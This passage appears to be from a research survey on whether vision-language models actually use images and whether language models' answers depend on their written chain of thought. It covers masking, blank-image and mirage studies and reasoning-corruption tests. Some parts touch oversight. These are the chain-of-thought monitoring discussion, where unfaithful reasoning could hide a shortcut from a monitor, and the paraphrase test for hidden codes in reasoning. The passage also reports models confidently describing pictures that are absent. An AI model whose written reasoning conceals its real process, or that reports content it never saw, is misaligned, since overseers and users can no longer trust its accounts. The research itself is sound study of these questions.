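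The swaps are easier to interpret because the right answer becomes "no". They changed most of Qwen3-VL-32B's answers, so those answers depended on the object. But after the swaps, models still wrongly said "yes" 27% to 63% of the time. On ordinary questions about absent objects, the seven models did so only 1% to 12% of the time. A general tendency to say "yes" would affect both kinds of question, so the extra errors probably come from the rest of the scene, such as a baseball field where one would expect a glove.

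Support for an answer also fell in cases where the answer stayed the same. On the questions whose right answer was "yes", the mean margin between "yes" and "no" fell from 4.56 for the original photographs to 2.20 with a mask, 1.14 with a box, 1.05 after a swap and −0.14 for the black picture. Masking the object removed about half of the margin, although most answers were still "yes".

### Redundancy, coarse cues or language habits

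Lan and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the remaining accuracy. The visual information may be redundant, the questions may need only coarse visual cues, or the model may answer from language patterns it has learned.

The evidence for redundancy comes from comparing two removals of the same size. Deleting 75% of the tokens at random lowered the scores of LLaVA and Qwen3-VL-4B by about 3%, while blackening 75% of the picture lowered each score by 18 points. In a 24-by-24 token grid, an object that fills a twentieth of the picture covers about 29 tokens, and about 7 of them survive the random deletion, whereas a solid black area can hide the object completely. The surviving tokens may also contain information about deleted ones, because the encoder mixes patches before the deletion. Lan and colleagues found that tokens from different regions became more alike in deeper layers.

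Coarse cues best explain the wrong answers after a swap, because the swap removes the object but leaves the scene intact. They may also explain why models remain accurate under moderate noise, which leaves large shapes visible.

Language habits explain little on POPE, where most models answered "no" when the picture was black, but they matter more in other tasks. On A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that combine pictures with general knowledge, the models scored 38% to 51% with a black picture and 77% to 90% with the photograph. Guessing would give 25%, since these questions normally have four options, although Lan and colleagues describe the lower scores as near chance. When Qwen3-VL-8B was asked to describe the black picture freely, 77% of the objects it mentioned were not in the original photograph, compared with 7% when it saw the photograph. The same model had answered "no"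 to every POPE question about a black picture, so whether language habits affect the output depends on the form of the question.

*Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Given noise in place of every picture, models correctly answered an average of 95% of ordinary common-sense questions, but far fewer questions about what was odd in a counterintuitive picture.

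### A grey picture and no picture

In the driving study by de Curtò and colleagues, models chose an action based on an overhead picture of a road. SmolVLM chose the same action on 90% of frames when a blank grey rectangle replaced the picture, but on only 10% when the prompt contained no image. Its choice evidently depended much more on whether there was an image than on what the image showed.

Even so, the 90% does not prove that SmolVLM ignores the road. In a check of the method, a simple program that based its actions on the pixels changed them on only 8% of frames when the image was blank. The prompt also mattered, since in a separate experiment SmolVLM changed its action on 11% of blanked frames under the standard prompt and 53% under a minimal one.

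MiniCPM-V-4.5 shows the opposite problem. It could tell a road from a blank image, but hardly anything else. It chose "slow" for 142 of 144 real frames and "stop" for all the grey ones. Its action changed on every frame when the picture turned grey, which would normally count as perfect evidence of image use. But when a frame from a different traffic scenario replaced the real one, its action stayed the same 99% of the time. Substituting another real picture is therefore a better test of whether the content matters.

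A changed action means even less for Kimi-K3, the model whose noise floor of 79% exceeded its response to the grey picture.

Of the five models that de Curtò and colleagues ran on remote servers, Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave the clearest evidence of using the image. It chose "stop" for every grey, noisy or missing image. On real frames, the median distance to the vehicle ahead was 5 metres when it chose "stop", 27 for "slow" and 33 for "left". But when the researchers mirrored the 50 frames on which it had chosen "left", it never switched to "right". The model responded to distance, but it apparently chose "left" for little reason beyond the road being clear.

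### Pictures that contradict expectations

It is easier to tell whether an answer came from the text or the picture when the two suggest different answers. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, used pictures such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, where the text alone suggests a parrot. They kept only the cases in which a model gave the expected answer without a picture, so an answer of "eagle" had to come from the picture. Eleven open models gave the answer shown in the picture in 64% to 82% of these cases.

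They then degraded either the surprising object or another region of the same size. Here the margin is the model's preference for the picture's answer over the expected one, measured in raw scores before conversion to probabilities. Blurring the object lowered the margin by 0.59 to 1.91, depending on the model. In ten of the eleven models, turning the object grey lowered the margin more than turning everything else grey. Turning an equal area elsewhere grey, a control missing from Lan and colleagues' masking experiments, changed the margin by at most 0.13.

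When the whole picture was heavily blurred, restoring the object's original sharpness also raised the share of picture-based answers, by 10 to 35 points in the nine models tested. Restoring an equal area elsewhere did little. Vankadaru and DuTell cropped pictures for three commercial models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. These models kept the picture-based answer in 83% to 91% of cases when they received only the object, and in 30% to 51% when they received a random crop of the same size.

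The pictures in this study make such a result more likely, because only the odd object in them supports the unexpected answer. On ordinary photographs, turning the object grey changed the margin of three LLaVA models about as much as turning everything else grey, but more than turning a random region of the same size grey.

The study also found that blurring a picture or adding noise to it can fail to degrade what the model receives. Three of the models shrink every picture to 224 or 336 pixels across, which undoes most of the blur or noise in a larger original. Clarity seemed to have no effect on these models when Vankadaru and DuTell degraded the full-size pictures, but it had an obvious effect when they degraded the shrunken ones instead.

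### Mirages

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models 200 questions about pictures, such as what type of fracture an X-ray showed, without attaching the picture or mentioning that it was missing. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described the nonexistent pictures more than 60% of the time on average. Asadi and colleagues call such an answer a mirage. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, report mirage rates of 57% to 75% for 14 models.

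Mirages are often correct. On six benchmarks, four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the pictures. Part of this is luck. On MicroVQA, which has five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the pictures and 43.8% without them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Random guessing would score 20%, and the model still kept 57% of its accuracy above that level.

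A model may use a picture even if its outputs don't shift when the picture is removed, because the wording and the picture may each be enough for the answer, like the two sentences that date the bridge. Asadi and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that such a system is "by definition" not grounding its reasoning in the picture, though elsewhere they say they do not claim that models never use images. High scores without pictures do show that a benchmark is a poor test of vision. A small text-only model, trained on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, outscored both the leading models and radiologists on held-out questions.

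Asadi and colleagues' remedy is to delete every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the picture. This removed 77% of MicroVQA, and GPT-5.1 then scored 15.4% on the remaining questions with the pictures. That score is below chance, which suggests that the filter kept questions whose wording leads models to a wrong answer. The score is weak evidence of how often GPT-5.1 uses pictures in general, and Asadi and colleagues recommend using filtered scores only to compare the models used in the filtering.

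Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for mirages among answers given with the picture. They labelled a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the picture. Simple probes predicted this label from the activity between layers with 57% to 75% accuracy on matched pairs of questions. Predicting the label doesn't show that the model ignored the picture, because the label is only a proxy based on the output, as Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge. They suspect that mirages have two causes, language habits and false visual content that the model builds internally, but leave the causal test to later work.

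Training gives models surprisingly little reason to look. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the best possible model that ignores the picture V with the best one that uses it. Q is the question, A the answer and H the remaining uncertainty. The difference in training loss is:

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the information the picture adds once the question is known. If the wording makes "yes" 95% likely and the picture determines the answer, the picture adds only 0.29 bits per question, compared with 1 bit when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Standard training data also contain no examples with missing or mismatched pictures, so the model never learns to decline to answer.

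Ahmed and colleagues added blank and wrong pictures to the training data, with a refusal as the correct response. The rate of mirages on such inputs fell from 45–88% to 3–18%, depending on the model. As a side effect, one model, trained four times, refused 3.5% to 25% of valid pictures, depending on the run. Most of the remaining mirages involved wrong pictures of the right kind, such as a different chest X-ray from the one the question was about.

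### Blanking the picture to check a claim

Some methods use a blank picture to decide whether to trust what a model says about the real one. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Again Before You Abstain*, calculate:

score of a claim = ℓ(claim | picture) − ℓ(claim | black picture)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability the model assigns to the claim's words. If the score is near zero, the method treats the claim as ungrounded and withholds it.

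For LLaVA-1.5-7B's claims that an object is present, the score separated true from false with an AUC of 0.84. The log-probability with the picture alone reached 0.81, so the black picture added little. Keeping the share of false claims below 5% meant withholding 82% of all claims. On POPE, the score's AUC ranged from 0.56 to 0.82 across four models and three sets of questions.

The score did little better than chance on claims such as "the cup is to the left of the plate", with an AUC of 0.57. A black picture removes both objects, so the claim and its reverse lose about the same amount of support. Xu and colleagues therefore replaced the black picture with a mirror image of the original, which makes a true claim about left and right false, and the AUC rose to 0.77. They also turned pictures upside down to check "above" and "below", but the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. They attribute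 this to how unusual upside-down pictures are.

If a claim remains just as likely when a black picture replaces the image, that is a good reason to withhold it when errors would be serious, but it does not prove that the model ignored the image. "The banana is yellow" is likely from the wording alone, so its probability would barely change even if the model had used the colour in the image. A banana recoloured blue would be a better test.

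A high score can also mislead. After Lan and colleagues' swaps, the object was gone, but the mean margin for "yes" was still 1.19 above its value for the black picture. The rest of the scene makes these false answers more likely, so a blank-image check would count them as visually supported.

*VAUQ* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) removes only the image patches that the model attends to most while answering, to reduce the influence of the background, and measures how much the model's uncertainty rises. Combining this rise with the original uncertainty identified wrong answers by LLaVA-1.5-7B with an AUC of 0.77 on a dataset that includes pictures contradicting expectations, against 0.64 for the best competing method. But uncertainty doesn't show which answer the model favors. If a model is 95% sure of "parrot" without those patches and 95% sure of "eagle" with them, its uncertainty can be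 the same in both runs even though the patches changed the answer. Comparing the probability of "eagle" in the two runs would reveal the effect.

Researchers can apply the same check to programs that detect false statements in captions. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test that replaced the pictures with blanks but kept the captions and correct labels the same. Two detectors still scored well on three models, apparently because they relied on a word's position in the caption.

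## Does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought looks like an explanation of the answer, and some researchers propose monitoring it for signs of error or misconduct. To test whether the answer depends on the chain of thought, researchers cut, corrupt or replace part of it and check whether the answer changes. Here the features being tested are sentences the model wrote, so it may be able to write them again.

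### Four tests from 2023

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a model with 175 billion parameters in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, and most later work builds on their tests. They generated 100 chains of thought, averaging four sentences each, for every question in eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They illustrate the tests with the question of what 5! equals, for which the full chain leads to the answer 120.

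| Test | Change to the chain of thought | Answer in the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | The chain stops after "5! = 1x2x3x4x5" | 50 |
| Added mistake | The second line gives the product as 100 | 100 |
| Paraphrase | "1 times 2 times 3" replaces "1x2x3" | 120 |
| Filler text | Rows of dots replace the whole chain | 100 |

For early answering, they cut each chain after every sentence in turn, asked the model for an answer, and compared it with the answer after the full chain. For added mistakes, a second model rewrote one sentence to include an error, and the original model wrote the rest of the chain. The scores below are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where they cut the chain or added a mistake.

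| Benchmark | Early answering | Added mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Some of the changes after an added mistake may be ordinary variation between runs, since the model writes the rest of the chain afresh.

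The filler test checked whether reasoning helps only by giving the model more text to compute over. Filler dots did not improve accuracy, which counts against that explanation. The paraphrase test checked whether the wording of the reasoning carries a hidden code. Accuracy stayed about the same when a model that had not seen the question reworded the beginning of each chain, which is evidence against a hidden code.

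Lanham and colleagues cut the written reasoning short or added a mistake to it, and took an unchanged answer as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, meaning that the model wrote the reasoning when its conclusion was already settled. But they write that post-hoc reasoning can still describe the model's real process correctly, and they had no separate way to observe that process.

High accuracy also limits what such a test can detect. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning. So it was right both times on at least 92% of questions, and at most 8% of its answers could differ, however closely it followed its reasoning. The same limit affects the study's best-known result. On seven of the eight benchmarks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger models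 often give less faithful reasoning. But a larger model can answer more questions correctly without reasoning, and its answers to those questions then stay the same whether or not it also uses the written reasoning.

Later researchers defined faithfulness by whether the answer changes when the written reasoning is altered. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a filler test that replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. The test labels the original chain faithful if the answer changes and unfaithful if it does not.

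Other models gave different results. In *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025) ran all four tests on two models that answer questions about sound recordings. Cutting the reasoning, adding errors to it or replacing it with dummy text often changed the answers, but paraphrasing it hardly ever did. Yet one of the models, Audio Flamingo 3, often still described sounds when it received silence instead of a recording, so the reasoning its answers depended on was not always based on the recording.

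### One corrupted step

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a version of the added-mistake test that controlled the kind and position of the error, and they classified the model's responses. They started with 7,691 questions that Gemma-2-9B, an open model, had answered correctly in at least three steps. They corrupted one step a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the chain, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. This produced 21,238 classifiable continuations.

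Suppose a problem says that a girl with five apples buys three more. The original step reads "5 + 3 = 8", and the corrupted one has her buying seven, for a total of 12. Jia and Mu distinguish three outcomes:

- In silent bypass, the model goes on to say that she has 8 apples and never mentions the 7.
- In self-correction, it objects that the problem says 3, not 7, and then gives the right answer.
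- In error propagation, it says that she now has 12 apples.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before the edit | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (hard reasoning) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu conclude that written reasoning is decorative on easy tasks and constrains the answer on tasks that are hard for the model. The 40.9% figure is probably too high. When two people checked a random sample of 60 continuations, they found error propagation in 24% of the hard-reasoning cases, compared with 44% under the original labels. The automatic scoring had marked some correct answers wrong when they were words or option letters. The order of the benchmarks stayed the same, with error propagation in 15% of the knowledge cases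 and none of the arithmetic cases.

The comparison also varied the kind of edit along with difficulty. The edits to the arithmetic problems changed numbers and operators, while those to the other two benchmarks inserted false statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. Jia and Mu therefore tested the missing combinations. False statements in school arithmetic led to errors in only 6.5% of cases, so the numerical edits were not the reason for the low rate there. Changed numbers in a harder arithmetic task led to errors in 64.5% of cases.

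In a statistical model of all the results, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation that the model could explain, and the kind of edit for 0.8%. The second figure understates how much the edit can matter, since on the harder arithmetic task false statements led to errors in only 18.6% of cases, 46 percentage points fewer than changed numbers did. The knowledge benchmark provides better evidence for the role of difficulty because its question format and kinds of edit were the same throughout. Error propagation there ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts, although the latter figure rests on 54 continuations.

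Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern, carrying errors through in 12.4%, 62.8% and 65.5% of cases on the three benchmarks. A DeepSeek model that had learned from a larger reasoning model did so much less often, in 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8% of cases. All three models are small by current standards, and Jia and Mu tested none with 70 billion parameters or more.

### When the answer survives because the model read the mistake

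When a mistake is added to a model's written reasoning, the final answer can stay correct because the model corrects the mistake. A model that writes "the problem says 3, not 7" must have processed the faulty step, since the 7 appears nowhere else. A test that compares only final answers would still count this case as evidence that the model ignores its reasoning. Lanham and colleagues' added-mistake test has this weakness, because their model could also correct the error as it continued.

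How often silent bypass occurs depends heavily on how it is defined. Jia and Mu had another language model, Claude Haiku, sort the surviving answers into bypass and self-correction, then repeated the sorting with four versions of its instructions. Among the 15,336 continuations without error propagation, the share of silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%.

The hardest cases are those in which the model uses the right value without comment. In one, the corrupted step stated that "not(True)" evaluates to True. The model then computed with False, the correct value, and never mentioned the claim. In their main instructions, Jia and Mu told the judge to count this as self-correction because the model had overridden the error. The 89.2% came from stricter instructions, which required some sign in the text that the model had noticed the error.

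Two people labelled 500 continuations. Their labels agreed with those from the strict instructions in 84% of the cases available for comparison, and with those from the main instructions in 63%. The self-correction rates in the table above are therefore probably too high. Even under the strict instructions, about a tenth of the unchanged answers followed an explicit correction. In those cases, of which there were more than 1,600, the answer stayed the same even though the model had read the step.

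The other nine-tenths remain ambiguous. A model that silently returns to 3 may never have used the 7, or it may have compared the 7 with the problem statement and discarded it. On school arithmetic, about 27% of the words and numbers that occurred only in the corrupted version of a step reappeared in bypass continuations, compared with 38% in continuations that carried the error through. Some of this overlap may be chance, because small numbers recur in arithmetic.

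Jia and Mu also trained a probe on Gemma's internal activity around the corrupted step. It distinguished bypass from the other outcomes with 79% accuracy, compared with 67% for always guessing the most common outcome. On a smaller sample labeled by humans, its accuracy was only 67%, compared with 61% for always guessing bypass. When they pushed the network's activity along a direction that another probe used, the outcomes hardly changed. These results therefore do not establish whether the model used the faulty step before it returned to the right value.

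### Is such reasoning any guide to the answer?

Researchers disagree about what to conclude when corrupting the chain does not change the answer. Jia and Mu warn that if the text does not drive the answer, a monitor may raise a false alarm over a mistake in the text or miss a shortcut behind a flawless chain. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, go further and treat necessity as part of faithfulness, so replacing a step the model relies on with an irrelevant fact should change the answer.

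Critics reply that a model can use a step and still reach the same answer without it. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* that deleting a sentence from the text does not delete the knowledge from the model's weights, so the model may reconstruct the missing step. The model usually still has access to the problem statement and the earlier steps too.

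Another objection is that the edited text is off-distribution. Jia and Mu acknowledge that no model would spontaneously write some of their corrupted steps, such as an abrupt claim that the answer is clearly the Golgi apparatus. A model's response to such a step may be poor evidence of how it treats reasoning it wrote itself. This matters less when the text comes from outside the model. Models increasingly work with search results, the output of other programs and notes from other models, any of which may contain errors, so a corrupted step is a realistic test of how they handle such text.

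The critics are right that an unchanged answer does not show that a step was unused. The practical worry remains, however, because if the written reasoning does not constrain the answer, readers need another reason to trust it. One internal computation might produce both the answer and an accurate description of how the model reached it. The text would then be a good guide to the computation even though changing the text would not change the answer. Jia and Mu accept that frequent bypass is compatible with this possibility. Corrupting the text cannot confirm it, because that tests only whether the text affects the answer.

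### Measuring confidence instead of answers

A corrupted step can weaken the model's preference for its answer without reversing it. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, therefore measure the margin between the right answer and its strongest rival, using the model's raw scores. They corrupt one step, delete the later ones and calculate:

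score = 100 × (margin with the full chain − margin after the edit) / |margin with the full chain|

If the margin falls from 4 to 3, the score is 25, even though the answer stays the same. Ye and colleagues first divide each margin by the typical spread of the model's raw scores, to make models comparable. This doesn't change the result, because the spread cancels out of the fraction.

On school arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model both scored above 96, so corrupting their reasoning removed almost the whole margin. On logic puzzles, Llama scored 84, DeepSeek 21 and Gemma-2-9B −52.5. Gemma solved 99% of these puzzles, and corrupting its reasoning increased its margin for the right answer by about half. This shows that Gemma's answers depended on the reasoning but did not benefit from it. Ye and colleagues instead interpret the result as a lack of dependence.

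Ye and colleagues also found that the effect peaked when they corrupted a step 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, and that steps after this point contributed little or nothing. In Jia and Mu's study, by contrast, errors spread most often from early steps (33.5%, compared with 22.5% for late ones). The results probably differ because Ye and colleagues' models had to answer immediately after the edit, while Jia and Mu's went on writing, so an early error had more steps in which to spread.

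Swaroop and colleagues use the log-probability of the original answer:

score of step i = log p(answer | original chain) − log p(answer | chain with step i replaced)

The replacement sentence is an irrelevant fact from a similar subject, reworded to match the model's style, and the model rewrites everything after it. A score of 0.5 means the original answer has become 1.6 times less likely. Below this level, according to Swaroop and colleagues, the model has typically either ignored the new sentence or corrected itself, so low scores don't distinguish between these two outcomes, which Jia and Mu tried to separate. Scores above 8, which mean the answer has become more than about 3,000 times less likely, usually come from incoherent text. When the text is incoherent, the drop reflects general disruption rather than the loss of one step.

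Swaroop and colleagues then trained three models on continuations with scores between these limits. This raised the average scores by between 48% and 1,722%, depending on the model and benchmark. They report no significant loss of accuracy, although Mistral-7B's accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 50% to 41%. The training target is also questionable as a measure of honest reasoning, because a model scores high when an irrelevant sentence leads it astray and low when it notices the sentence and recovers.

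### Resampling a step

An investigator can also return to the point just before a sentence and let the model write a new one, instead of editing the sentence. Every word then comes from the model, which answers the objection that edited text is unnatural. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this with a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on ten hard mathematics problems. For each problem, they took one reasoning chain that ended in a right answer and one that ended in a wrong answer. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

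For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it. From the second group, they selected those in which the new sentence had a different meaning, as measured by a program that compares sentences. Then they calculated:

importance of a sentence = D(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after the original)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers. Selecting sentences with a different meaning matters because the model often restates the step in other words, and such a continuation doesn't show what happens without the step.

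Under resampling, sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or returned to an earlier point had the most influence on the final answer. When Bogdan and colleagues used early answering instead, stopping the same chains after each sentence and forcing an answer, the largest shifts came from calculations. These results are compatible because a calculation can supply the number that the answer needs, but the model will usually carry out that calculation anyway once it has chosen a plan. Early answering therefore measures a large effect at the sentence that produces the number, while resampling measures it at the earlier sentence that made the calculation likely.

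In a third test, Bogdan and colleagues blocked the network's attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on each later sentence. The results correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 chains, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20. Some of this disagreement is expected, because blocking attention isolates the direct effect of one sentence on another, while resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences between them.

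Resampling can underestimate a step's importance if the model returns to the same idea later. Suppose a model solves a problem 90% of the time with a certain plan and 40% of the time if the plan never appears. After an investigator replaces the sentence that introduces the plan, the plan reappears in 80% of continuations. Overall accuracy is then 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%, so the plan seems to add 10 percentage points to accuracy rather than 50. *Thought Branches* (2025) addresses this by counting how many times an investigator must intervene to keep an idea out, and by measuring the idea's importance only over chains in which it never appears. This is similar to masking every copy of a fact in a document.

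### Unlearning a step from the weights

Removing an idea from the written reasoning still leaves the relevant knowledge in the model. Tutek and colleagues therefore distinguish contextual faithfulness, which is whether the answer responds to changes in the written text, from parametric faithfulness, which is whether the text matches the knowledge in the weights that the model relies on. They test parametric faithfulness by changing the weights.

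In one test, researchers have the model write a chain of thought, which they split into sentences. For each sentence, they train a separate copy of the model to make that sentence less likely, changing only a part of the network that is thought to store facts. The altered copy then answers the question without writing any reasoning. The strict version of the measure counts a chain as faithful if this training changes the answer for at least one sentence. A graded version records how far the probability of the original answer falls for each sentence.

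The removal is deliberately incomplete, because reducing a sentence's probability to zero would damage the model's ability to write. In the Llama and Mistral models tested, unlearning lowered the probability of the target sentence by between 21% and 72% on average, depending on the model and dataset. It also changed about 2% to 5% of the answers to other questions. These side effects add up under the strict measure. If each unlearning has an independent 3% chance of changing an answer by accident, a chain of five sentences has a 14% chance of passing for that reason alone.

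Tutek and colleagues list three explanations for an unchanged answer: the method failed to remove the knowledge the model relied on, the model could reach the answer in several valid ways, or the written reasoning was unfaithful. They therefore treat their score as a lower bound on faithfulness, although the accidental changes could raise it above the true figure. Because the altered model writes no reasoning, a changed answer shows that the answer relied on the knowledge stated in the sentence, but not that the model used the sentence itself after writing it.

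Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three models to score better on one faithfulness measure at a time and checked whether their scores on the others also improved. Training on the parametric measure improved contextual scores in 47 of 55 cases. Training on contextual measures improved the parametric score in 40 of 48 cases, but the size of the improvement varied widely.

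The contextual tests agreed less well with one another. Training on one of Lanham and colleagues' four tests improved the score on another in 45 of 72 cases on a science benchmark and 51 of 72 on a logic benchmark, compared with an expected 36 if scores were equally likely to rise or fall. A chain of reasoning that passes one of these tests may therefore fail another, and combining the results into one "faithfulness" score would hide the difference.

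### Judged and measured importance

All these tests need many runs of the model, so it would be convenient if a reader could pick out the important steps from the text. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) seems to offer evidence that this is possible. Two experts labelled more than 1,000 chains as faithful or unfaithful, and Shen and colleagues compared several automatic methods with these labels. Language models acting as judges generally did better than perturbation tests. For GPT-4o-mini on algebra problems, early answering scored 10.7 out of 100, hardly better than random labels at 10.1, while a judge that read the whole chain scored 54.5. Adding mistakes worked better on algebra, where each step tends to depend on the one before, than on factual questions, where an edit often hit a step that the answer did not need.

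But the experts could not observe the models' internal reasoning either. They relied on visible signs, such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations, so the comparison favors a judge that reads the same text. It shows which methods agree with careful readers, but it doesn't show which ones identify the steps that matter to the model.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, compared judges with measured importance instead. They generated 50 continuations from each point in a chain and recorded how often they led to the original answer. The importance of a step, which they call its advantage, is:

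advantage = P(original answer | text up to and including the step) − P(original answer | text before the step)

They count a step as consequential if they can be at least 95% confident that it changes this probability by more than 0.1.

While solving a geometry problem, a model wrote two similar-looking sentences about whether it had made an error. The first was about the problem set-up, and the probability of the model's final answer did not change. The second was about the coordinates of one point, where the model found a wrong sign, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

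Capable language models identified consequential steps better than a baseline based only on how common such steps are, but they fell well short of the accuracy that measurement noise would allow. Training a model for the task helped a good deal on chains that ended in a wrong answer, but much less on chains that ended in a right one. People seem to have similar difficulty. In Tutek and colleagues' study, readers did not find the steps whose unlearning most affected the answer to be plausible explanations of it.

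Du and colleagues also found that consequential steps were rare, especially on easy problems, which fits Jia and Mu's results. But a step with a low advantage can still matter. Suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time after writing a certain formula and 10% of the time after writing anything else, and it writes the formula in 95% of continuations. Before the step, the probability of a correct answer is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, so the formula's advantage is only 0.04, below the threshold. Bogdan and colleagues' method, which compares the formula only with sentences that mean something else, would measure the full 80-point difference in accuracy.
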